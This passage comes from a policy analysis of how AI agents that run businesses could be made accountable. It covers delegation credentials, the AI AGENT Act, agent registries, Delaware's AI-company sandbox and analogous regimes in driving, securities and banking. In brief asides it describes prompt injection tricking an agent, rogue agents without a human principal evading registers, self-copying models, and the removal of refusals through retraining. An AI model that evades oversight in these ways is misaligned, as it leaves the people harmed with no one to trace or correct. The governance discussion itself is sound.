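5. Both firms log the order, the credential and the result of the checks.

Suppose the agent then orders 40,000 cups by mistake, for $4,000. The manufacturer's software rejects the order because it exceeds the limit, even if the owner is asleep. Listing a director on a company register would not have stopped the order. But if the agent places a $400 order with each of ten manufacturers, each will see a valid order. A monthly limit would prevent this only if someone, perhaps the wholesaler's bank, kept a running total across all the sellers.

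Revocation may be even more useful than the limit. An owner who notices the extra orders can revoke the credential, and every seller that checks the list will then refuse the agent. This gives the owner some power over the agent, even without the password to its control panel. Blycha and colleagues include a "legal kill switch" of this sort in their design.

### When agents hire other agents

The purchasing agent might ask another firm's sourcing agent to find cheaper cups, and the sourcing agent might ask a third firm's freight agent to book a lorry. In a sound chain of delegation, each agent gives the next a signed credential that is narrower than its own and refers back to it. The purchasing agent can spend $1,000, the sourcing agent $500 and the freight agent $80. A haulier that receives the booking can follow the signatures back to the wholesaler.

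The chain can break in several places.

| What goes wrong | What the haulier sees | What might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The purchasing agent shares its own credential and key | The purchasing agent, although another agent made the booking | A separate credential for every agent |
| The sourcing agent uses its own firm's credential | The sourcing firm, and no sign of the wholesaler | A duty to show the whole chain |
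| The owner revokes the first credential, but the haulier checks only the last | A valid booking | Checking every credential in the chain |
| The freight agent shuts down and its logs disappear | A valid booking that nobody can explain | Logs that an outside firm keeps |
| The wholesaler is one of two LLCs that own each other | A verified company with no human owner | A duty to name a human at the top |

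Using the sourcing firm's own credential can be right. If that firm buys the cups and resells them, it is the haulier's customer and should answer for the booking. Problems arise when the sourcing firm believes it is only passing on the wholesaler's order, while the wholesaler believes it has hired an independent supplier. A credential could record which arrangement applies, but only after the two firms have agreed on one.

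Blycha and colleagues would anchor each agent to "one or more identified legal persons", and Hadfield and colleagues also trace agents to a legal person. But a company is a legal person, so the trail could end at a company that no human owns, even if every signature in the chain is genuine. Better software cannot close this gap. Arbel and colleagues would close it by requiring identifiable human owners, but an owner might still look only at the bank balance.

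### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal for a register of this kind comes from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill mainly aims to promote competition. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who could choose an independent agent to shop for them instead of Amazon's Alexa. Platforms would have to admit such agents, and the agents' providers would have to register in return.

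The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), requires every "custodial user agent provider" to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents use a large online platform's interface. The term covers anyone who operates or offers agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with such a platform, including a user who runs an agent only for themselves. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, but it or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days.

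A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so the draft would apply to only a small part of the wholesaler's business. The wholesaler might have to register as the purchasing agent's provider if the agent bought napkins through an online marketplace that large, but would not have to if it bought cups from a manufacturer with 3,000 customers. The pricing agent would probably never need registration, since it only watches competitors and changes the wholesaler's own prices.

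The draft AI AGENT Act does not require platforms to block unregistered providers. It says a platform "may revoke or deny access" if the provider has not registered. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, goes further and says that only registered agents could access large platforms. The news site CyberScoop reports that the FTC could remove a provider from its list but could not bar platforms from using that provider. A provider that used the interface without registering would still break the law, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

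An unregistered agent may also have an easier way to access a website. The bill creates a separate means of access for registered agents but leaves the ordinary one open, and Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not deal with agents that take over a user's browser and visit a website as if they were the user.

It is also unclear how firmly the register would tie an agent to a human. CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the June draft doesn't expressly require this. It would require the FTC to make rules ensuring that requests made on a user's behalf are verifiable and that users can easily revoke an agent's authority. It also gives NIST, the US standards institute, 180 days to find or write technical standards for delegation credentials and for checking an agent's identity and registration. The FTC could require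 a link to a human in its rules. But the draft registers providers, so one entry might cover a million agents, each working for a different person.

The draft is stricter on sub-agents. An agent could not pass its authority to another firm's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first. The wholesaler's owner would have to approve the sourcing agent before it bought anything on a large platform. If the owner gave a standing permission for "any sourcing agent", a court would have to decide whether that was specific enough.

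Agents would also have to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told the agent to delete. The exception protects a shopper who doesn't want a permanent list of every medicine they bought. But it could be a serious weakness when an agent runs a business, because the owner is the user and could order the agent to delete records an injured customer would need in court.

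The bill that Warner introduced in July appears close to the draft. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is also 25 pages long and cites the same statutes, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same system of registration, certification and penalties per affected user. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The firm says the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The June draft only calls for a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes.

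Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that providers can yet meet some of the duties. They can record what an agent did, but nobody can yet reliably explain why it did it, and when many agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any one of them. Goodman also worries about having the FTC as registrar, because it would decide which agents may enter the country's largest online markets while answering more directly to the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies.

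### Registers that work like licence plates

Hadfield and colleagues propose a design that could start without a new law or government body. It came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent registers with an independent registry, which ties it to a principal and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by, but someone who has been harmed can ask the registry to trace it.

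The registry also keeps a profile of each agent, listing the models it runs on, the tests those models have been through, the principal, the scope of the agent's authority, and who granted it. Sellers decide how much of this to check. A manufacturer might sell the wholesaler $400 worth of cups without looking at the identifier, but ask for the principal's name before letting the agent buy $50,000 worth on credit. Similarly, people already need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

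Making the checks optional keeps the system cheap, but a seller who badly wants an order can skip them. The seller bears only part of the risk. If the wholesaler's agent buys cheap cups that split when filled with soup, a café's customer needs to trace the wholesaler, but that customer had no say in whether the manufacturer ran the checks. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption of their own scheme won't be enough, and consider legal mandates instead.

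Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would do much more than identify AI agents. It would register each AI system as a legal object and attach a machine-readable legal instrument to it, which software would evaluate as the agent acts. The instrument could take account of the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. If the wholesaler's contracts agent were about to describe ordinary cups as compostable, the software could in principle check the claim against advertising law before the agent sent it.

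Such a system might prevent some harm rather than only help trace it. But someone would have to write advertising law in a form that software could apply to a sentence about cups, and lawyers often disagree about how the law applies to much simpler sentences. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants who stay outside the architecture among its limits, and they leave empirical validation open. They also discuss making registration a condition of economic participation, which would put much more pressure on the wholesaler than an optional check by a manufacturer.

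Hoel and Aguirre also want AI systems to be registered, to be under human control, and to make decisions that people can read. Each entry in their register would therefore have to lead to a human in charge, and verifying that someone is in charge is harder than verifying the legal person in Hadfield and colleagues' design.

Official schemes have taken other routes, and the three described here would not put the wholesaler's purchasing agent on a public register. Since 2022 China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion to file details with its internet regulator, but the filing describes a service and its provider, not each agent that acts for a customer. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is voluntary guidance for companies on limiting the risks of their agents and making humans meaningfully accountable for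 them. In February 2026 NIST began consulting on how to apply existing identity standards to AI agents.

### What a valid identity proves

A manufacturer that completes every check knows that a registry verified the wholesaler, that the wholesaler authorised the holder of a particular key to buy packaging, and that the authority was still in force when the order arrived. But it doesn't know whether the owner has heard of the order, and it can't rule out that someone has stolen the key or that hidden instructions on a website have tricked the agent into ordering something the owner doesn't want. This trick, called prompt injection, works because AI systems sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read.

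An agent can also make mistakes while acting within its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected. The hotel would find the agent's credential valid. But a credential is better evidence of the agent's authority than of the user's intention, so a court would still have to decide whether the user must pay.

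A registered identity therefore helps with some of the five conditions of accountability much more than others. It provides identification, and revocation adds some power. Logs help a person explain what the agent did, though not necessarily why. The court can sanction someone only if the identity can be traced to a person or company with something to lose. Registration helps least with knowledge, because the wholesaler's owner could set the agent's limits in January, ignore it for the rest of the year, and hold a valid credential throughout.

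A registry could make credentials expire every month, so that owners had to look at their agents' orders before renewing. Some owners would do so, but others would have another agent renew the credentials. The registry could prevent this by requiring owners to appear in person, but that would be burdensome for a business with four agents and unworkable for one with thousands.

### Privacy, downloadable models and agents without papers

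A register of agents could reveal a lot about the people behind them. An agent that shops, books travel and arranges medical appointments leaves a record of most of its user's life, and the wholesaler's orders would show a rival which suppliers it uses and what it pays. Hadfield and colleagues' identifiers are pairwise, which in existing login standards means that each counterparty sees a different one, so two manufacturers could not compare identifiers to find out that they had the same customer. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process after an agent caused harm.

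This works well where courts are independent and registries are secure. In a country where the government can order the registry to hand over everything, the same design would let officials easily see what people ask their agents to do. Pseudonyms also make it harder for people who are harmed to get redress. A café owner cheated by an agent would have to persuade the registry or a court to reveal whose agent it was, and may not bother over a $300 order. Businesses have a weaker claim to secrecy than private individuals, so a law could require an AI-run wholesaler to disclose its name to every trading partner but let a person's shopping agent stay pseudonymous.

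Downloadable models raise another difficulty, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an agent on one with no AI company involved to register it or switch it off. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act partly covers this case by treating a user who runs their own agent as its provider. Most of the designs also control access to other people's systems, not the model, so the owner of a home-made agent could run it without a credential, but a manufacturer that required one would not sell it cups.

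That works only if sellers can recognise an agent. A police officer can see that a car has no licence plate, but an agent without a credential looks like a human customer to a website. Hadfield and colleagues cite figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. To keep unregistered agents out, a seller might have to make every customer prove they are human, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues want to keep small.

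Some agents would avoid registers. Hadfield and colleagues worry about agents with no human principal that run on poorly monitored computers, and Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Strict identity checks at banks could push such agents towards cryptocurrencies, which generally have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs them to. But someone running a downloaded model could remove that refusal with further training.

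Registration would be easier to enforce on the wholesaler than on a rogue agent on a hidden server, because the wholesaler's bank, its warehouse and the cafés it supplies could all require it to register.

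## Licensing businesses that AI agents run

A bank that demands a registered identity learns whose agents it is dealing with. Under a licensing law, the state also decides whether those agents may trade. A registrar normally has to accept valid papers, and Argentina's draft would allow only 24 hours to accept those of a simplified share company. A licensing authority can refuse an application, and the wholesaler may not sell any cups until it has a licence. The authority can also set conditions, such as a $5,000 limit on each order the purchasing agent places, and relax them after a year without problems. If the wholesaler breaks a condition, the authority can withdraw the licence, and the business has to stop trading.

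These powers create a lot of work for the authority, which has to judge the agents before it has seen them trade and then keep watching them. It may also hesitate to use its strongest penalty, since closing a wholesaler that supplies cups to 300 cafés would force all of them to find another supplier.

Delaware has drafted the nearest thing to a licence for businesses that AI agents run, although no business would have to get one.

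### How a company would enter Delaware's trial

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state exempts chosen firms from some rules.

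The owner of the cup wholesaler could not apply as an individual, because the draft accepts only entities organised under Delaware law and does not count individuals as entities. The owner would first have to form an ordinary company, say Cup Holdings LLC. Cup Holdings would then describe in its application what it wanted to test, the risks to the public, its plan for winding the test down, and any criminal convictions or regulatory trouble among its key people.

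The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would administer the trial and have ten business days to review the application. A committee would normally decide within 30 days of the filing. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of Delaware's AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary would choose the other two members. Approval would require six votes. Cup Holdings would then form the AIC, become its only member and have 24 months to complete the test. The whole trial would last 30 months.

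The application would also list the state laws from which Cup Holdings wanted an exemption. Delaware's permission would therefore loosen the law for the businesses it supervised, whereas a licence usually only restricts them. The agency that enforces each law could veto the request, and criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply. When Spotlight Delaware asked two members of the committee that proposed the bill what rules companies might want to escape, neither could foresee any.

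The AIC could test its business only with counterparties, which the draft also limits to entities. It could sell cups to an incorporated café, but not to someone buying them for a birthday party. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the plan with Luna's shop in San Francisco, but a shop like that could not serve its ordinary customers if it joined the trial. This limit would protect consumers from bad bargains but not from harm, and a person who burned their hand on one of the AIC's cups would never have received the AIC's warnings.

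### Conditions and penalties

Cup Holdings would have to give the AIC enough money to become and remain "adequately capitalized". The AIC would need enough capital for its business and would have to pay its debts on time. It would also need at least a minimum amount of cash, and assets worth more than its liabilities plus that minimum. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If the minimum were $50,000, an AIC with $110,000 in liabilities would need at least $50,000 in cash and more than $160,000 in assets. It would pass both tests with $180,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash.

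Cup Holdings would also have to swear that it had the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent, which is close to the power an accountable person needs. But the draft does not require anyone to watch the agent being switched off, and the company could swear that it had this ability even if its only engineer had just resigned. The committee could sensibly ask for a demonstration before approving the application.

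Before dealing with a café, the AIC would have to disclose Cup Holdings' name and contact details, the test's end date, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. A café that went ahead would have agreed to bring any dispute before Delaware's Court of Chancery, which might deter a café in Sacramento from pursuing a $300 complaint.

The manager would have to document every action in a signed record. Under the trial, records include everything the agent receives or produces, and Cup Holdings would have to keep those from the ordinary course of business for at least two years after the trial. An inspector could reconstruct much more from these records than from a quarterly report. The weakness is that the agent would write the log of its own conduct, and nobody outside the business would have to keep a copy.

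The administrator could immediately suspend or end the test and order the AIC dissolved, on grounds including breaking the law, operating outside the approved business and acting against "public policy". Cup Holdings could appeal to the committee but could not appeal the committee's decision. Creditors, the Attorney General and the Secretary of State could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

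On paper, these powers are stronger than those of most company registrars. But the Secretary of State would administer the trial, chair the committee that hears appeals and, as a sponsor of the plan, want it to succeed. The Secretary might close a small, troublesome wholesaler quickly but take much longer to close a famous company whose failure would embarrass the state.

### Whether any individual answers for the company

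Individuals would have several roles in the trial, and one person could hold most of them.

| Individual | What the draft requires | What they would answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point of contact | Deals with the committee and the administrator | Their own false statements, under general law |
| Member representative | Acts for Cup Holdings and accepts the authority of Delaware's courts | No stated duty to supervise the agent |
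| Signer of the AIC's filings | Affirms under penalty of perjury that they are accurate | Losses from information they knew was wrong |
| Officer of the registered agent | Is generally at its Delaware office to receive court papers | Nothing about how the business behaves |

None of these people would have to understand the AI agent, read its log or know how to stop it. Trading partners might not learn their names either. The disclosure to cafés names Cup Holdings, and the public certificate of formation may contain only six items, which do not include the member representative's name. The registered agent, a firm that receives legal papers for the company, would have to keep that person's details, but the file Cup Holdings gave the committee would be exempt from public records requests.

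The draft instead treats the AI agent as the company's mind. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training, and that the agent intends its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could foresee. Suppose the contracts agent assures a café that ordinary cups are safe for boiling soup. The agent could probably have worked out from its training that thin paper cups may split, so the café would not have to find an employee who knew better. This addresses the problem of proving intent when a company has no staff. But the draft does not extend the agent's presumed knowledge to Cup Holdings or anyone behind it.

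The AIC alone would owe its debts. Under the draft, creditors could not hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. This protection applies only if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted. Even then, the member would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

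The capital rules could weaken the shield more than the drafters intended. Suppose a customer burned by the soup sues the AIC for $300,000. If the whole claim counts as a liability, the AIC needs more than $460,000 in assets to remain adequately capitalised, and it has $180,000. Cup Holdings would have to supply the missing $280,000, and a creditor could enforce that duty. Read literally, the draft would make the member pay most of a claim that the shield is supposed to protect it from. A court might reject this reading, since the draft also says that a member is not liable "directly or indirectly" for the company's debts merely because it is the member.

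According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, the blogger Ann Lipton has questioned whether the AIC would give owners the protection they want. Even on the strictest reading, though, Cup Holdings would be the one that has to pay. When it applies, Cup Holdings must prove that it has adequate capital, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital, so Cup Holdings might have little left by the time of the lawsuit. The wholesaler's owner would then normally lose only the investment.

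The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which might require some supervision. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so Cup Holdings would have to sue itself to enforce them. A receiver might bring the claim if a court wound up the AIC, but only after the harm had occurred.

Individuals would therefore answer for their own actions, but not for the AIC's conduct merely because they held a position in it. The draft also discourages people from taking over from the agent. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to run the company until it designated a new agent, which it would have to do within 30 days. After 30 days without an AI agent, a court could dissolve the AIC. An owner who found that a human manager did the job better would have to move the business into another kind of company.

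### The dispute over the Delaware draft

In July 2026, the sponsors argued for the proposal. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban on autonomous companies would probably fail, and that a legal identity gives people harmed by an agent someone to sue. They expect the activity to move offshore to places no court can reach if the United States offers no accountable home for such businesses. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told its members that agents already make transactions and that it is unclear who is responsible when things go wrong.

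The trial would produce better records than an ordinary LLC that defers to its agents. But an injured customer can already sue an LLC, and the wholesaler could keep using one without a log, a warning to cafés or minimum capital. John Nay himself argued in *Science* in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. The AIC would mostly attract owners who wanted the extra protection or were willing to accept inspection, so legislators would learn little from their good conduct about owners who stayed away.

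Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" governments can offer in exchange for audits and transparency. Delaware's bargain is similar, but most of what the state learned would stay confidential. The committee could publish interim reports but would only have to publish a final one, so the public might not learn much until after the trial ended.

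Delaware also has money at stake. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so 20,000 of them would add $20 million, or about 1 per cent of what the state collects from companies. A 30-month trial is unlikely to attract that many, so the state's financial interest lies in making the AIC permanent, which Patibanda-Sanchez has said is the aim if the trial goes well.

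Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework with the state. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that one author of the public case would run the programme and the other founded a firm that helped design it. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes a Norm Ai product that checks an agent's actions against its authority and creates a record as it works. The draft does not require anyone to buy this product, but its logging duty would give AICs a reason to buy something like it. Norm Ai's part in writing the rule makes it more important for someone independent to decide whether the trial has worked, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

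Critics have focused on the liability shield. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and lacked a well-developed justification. Jenkins asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Baker's objection is more useful because ordinary owners already have limited liability, and the sponsors have not explained why the owners of an AIC need protection from arguments that still work against other business owners. The Innovation Attorney also questions whether courts in other states would respect the shield when their own residents sued.

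On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on the plan, including safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. As of 19 November, according to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and because it would impose a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

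### A company that answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, instead of a human driver, responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The government can authorise a car to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute and financial standing, and must ensure that the car keeps meeting the standard for authorisation. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

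A person in the driving seat cannot normally be convicted of speeding while the car drives itself, though they must take over when it properly signals them to. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The law so avoids turning the person in the seat into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The Act still requires authorised companies and licensed operators to each nominate an individual responsible for the information they give to regulators. If the company lies about safety or hides something relevant to it, that individual can face prosecution too, unless they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. They are not responsible for the car's driving errors. This duty is narrower than directing the business, but one competent person could realistically carry it out.

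Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left much of the scheme to later regulations. As of June 2025, the Department for Transport planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the main scheme does not yet have a track record.

A similar law for commerce could require the developer of the contracts agent to get it authorised before any business let it sign contracts alone. If the agent then told a café that ordinary cups could hold boiling soup, the developer would be responsible for the statement. One authorisation could cover thousands of wholesalers, so they wouldn't each have to apply. The law would also put the duty on the people most able to correct the agent.

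But commerce is harder to test than driving. The British Act measures cars against careful and competent human drivers, and the rules of the road are much the same for everyone. Nobody has an equivalent standard for buying cups, because an order for 40,000 may be a mistake for one wholesaler and a good purchase for another. Owners also give their agents instructions, and a developer could reasonably refuse to answer for an agent whose owner had told it to raise profit by any means. The law would therefore have to divide responsibility between the developer and the owner.

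### Registering the people behind trading algorithms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American brokerage firms. Since January 2017, it has required people at these firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and similar securities, or if they supervise or direct that work from day to day. They must pass an examination, and FINRA can fine, suspend or bar them for misconduct.

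FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one registered person who understood both the trading strategy and the software that carried it out. A programmer who only writes code to someone else's specification does not normally have to register. The rule also excludes systems that only pass complete orders on to a market.

At the wholesaler, an equivalent rule would apply to the engineer who set up the purchasing agent and to the supervisor who reads its larger orders. Ordinary company registers list neither of them. An owner who did both jobs would have to take the examination. Someone who lent their name for $5,000 a year would also have to pass it, so people willing to do this would be harder to find and would charge more. But the examination would test only what a person knew on the day they took it, so passing would not prove that they review the agent's current orders.

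FINRA can make its rule work partly because it already oversees the firms. A brokerage must join FINRA before it can deal with the public, and FINRA's examiners visit it and read its records. FINRA has a little over 3,000 member firms, which share many products and rules. A general regulator would have to test agents that buy cups, rent out flats, book lorries and write advertisements. One examination could hardly cover all of this, and a separate one for each trade would take years to write.

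### Which businesses would need a licence

Delaware's draft avoids having to define an AI-run business because companies choose whether to apply to join the trial. A compulsory licence would need a definition that still worked when owners tried to evade it.

The test in Argentina's draft is whether a company needs employees for its ordinary operation. The wholesaler could avoid being classed as a company without employees by hiring a clerk to label boxes, even if its four agents made every decision about money. The test might also cover a business with no staff whose owner directs everything, such as a consultant who works alone and uses an agent to send invoices. People who worry about firms without people are not worried about businesses like that.

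Counting decisions gives odd results too. Suppose the wholesaler's agents make several hundred thousand price changes and purchases a year, committing $750,000 in total, and the owner makes one decision, a $250,000 warehouse contract. The agents make well over 99 per cent of the decisions but commit only 75 per cent of the money. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the wholesaler would need a licence if the law counted decisions, but not if it measured their value. The owner could also change the count by approving 500 price changes with a single click.

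A definition based on supervision, like Delaware's, comes closer to what matters, but it would give the owner a reason to pay someone to sit idly in front of a dashboard. An idle human lets a business comply on paper with a duty to name a responsible person, but could exempt it altogether from a law that licenses unsupervised businesses. Inspectors would have to judge the quality of the supervision before they knew whether the licensing law applied.

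A law would probably work better if it defined the business by what its agents can do without approval. It could require a licence if agents can commit a firm to spending more than $100,000 a month, borrow money or dismiss workers. The wholesaler's bank could confirm the spending limit, and inspectors could test it by having an agent attempt a payment above it. The owner might split the business into five companies with limits of $90,000 each, so the law would have to add together the limits of companies under common control. The law would also cover some familiar software, such as a supermarket's automatic reordering system. The legislature would have to exempt such systems or accept that large firms have been partly AI-run for years.

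### What a licence would cost and whom it would protect

Licensing general commerce could take far more officials than Delaware's trial. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state. If 1 per cent needed a licence and a committee spent one hour on each, the committee would need about 23,000 hours, or more than eleven years of full-time work. A real authority would have hundreds of staff and standard forms, but its licence would become more like a register as it relied more on those forms.

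The expense would also favour large firms. Suppose fees, logs and legal advice cost every licensed wholesaler $40,000 a year. A newcomer that sells two million cups a year would pay 2 cents a cup, a serious burden if it buys them for 10 cents each. An established rival that sells 200 million would pay 0.02 cents a cup. Established firms would therefore have a reason to support strict rules, and they might also advise the authority on what those rules should require. Delaware's committee would reserve two seats for people who have developed or implemented AI, and the draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own for them.

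Some of this protection is a benefit to those who fear firms without people. If the licence made agent-run wholesalers more expensive, wholesalers that employ people would have longer to adapt, and cafés would pay a little more for cups. But the rule would treat a wholesaler with thirty human buyers the same as a large company that could easily afford to license its agents, so it might protect the large company from small competitors without keeping any more people in charge.

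A state could reduce these costs by requiring a licence only where mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse, such as when agents lend money, dismiss staff or sell dangerous goods. Most cup wholesalers would not need one. Other businesses could avoid the requirement by leaving those decisions to a human, which would also serve the legislature's aim if it wanted people in charge.

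## What personal accountability rules have done in banking, accounting and employment

Reserving a decision for a human helps only if the human takes the job seriously. Banks, listed companies and large employers have long worked under rules that make particular people responsible, so there is some evidence on whether such rules change conduct. Much of it comes from managers who say they now behave better, and fewer studies have measured what firms did.

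### How British banks divide responsibility

In 2013 a UK parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

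The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how firms assign responsibilities. The rules list senior management functions, each with its own duties. For example, the holder of the finance function manages the firm's financial resources and reports on them to the board, while the head of operations is responsible for its technology. The firm divides further responsibilities, such as outsourcing, among its senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm combines the information in a map, so the regulator can look up who was responsible for a computer system that fails.

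A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. They must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules. They can delegate work, but must also take reasonable steps when they do. A manager whose department breaks a rule has not breached this duty if they made the checks a sensible person in the post would have made. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs. Anyone hiring a senior manager or certified employee must ask for references covering the previous six years, so a bad record should follow a person from bank to bank.

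Under similar rules, the cup wholesaler would have to record who was responsible for pricing, purchasing, contracts and payments. If it had only one human, that person would be listed for all four. That would solve part of the problem the commission identified, since a lone director can't shift responsibility to a committee, but the director could still claim ignorance.

### What managers reported and what the records show

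For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, questioned its own supervisors and reviewed its records. It also cited a survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body. The results look much better in the surveys than in the records.

| Evidence | Where it came from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour in the industry improved | Senior managers | 94% agreed |
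| Behaviour in the industry improved | Firms' governance staff | 96% agreed |
| The regime helped hold individuals to account | PRA supervisors | About 70% agreed |
| Leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong | Bank employees | 58% agreed in 2016, 66% in 2019 |
| Firms disciplined senior managers for breaking conduct rules | Firms' reports to the PRA | 16 reports in about four and a half years |
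| Firms cut pay after serious failures | Firms' data for 2014 to 2018 | Nearly 400 events, with no confirmed extra effect from the regime |

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the firms the PRA surveyed were less than 10 per cent of the 1,500 it regulates. A more serious problem than the sample size is that banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the PRA itself advised caution for this reason. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. These managers also reported more caution about risk, but there was less evidence of change among other staff.

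The employee survey is more independent, because staff were judging their leaders. The rise of eight percentage points is encouraging, but the survey covered a wider range of staff by the end of the period, and it didn't compare these banks with similar ones outside the regime. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway as the crisis receded and banks replaced their leaders.

In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146. It had never formally rejected a candidate, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some perhaps after learning that rejection was likely. Regulators interviewed only about 5 per cent of candidates. The approval requirement may still deter unsuitable people from applying, and they would not appear in a count of rejections.

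Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concludes that the regime is fit for purpose in principle but falls short in practice. That seems fair on this evidence. Senior bankers probably did become more careful about documenting and checking their work, but nobody has shown how much harm this prevented.

### How often the regulators punish anyone

Penalties were rare in the early years. *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime 'fit for purpose'* (Lawther, 2020) reports figures that a consultancy obtained from the FCA under freedom of information law. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, mostly over conduct that predated the regime. About 7,850 senior posts came under its rules.

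The first well-known penalty under the regime was for a chief executive's personal conduct. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley of Barclays about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job.

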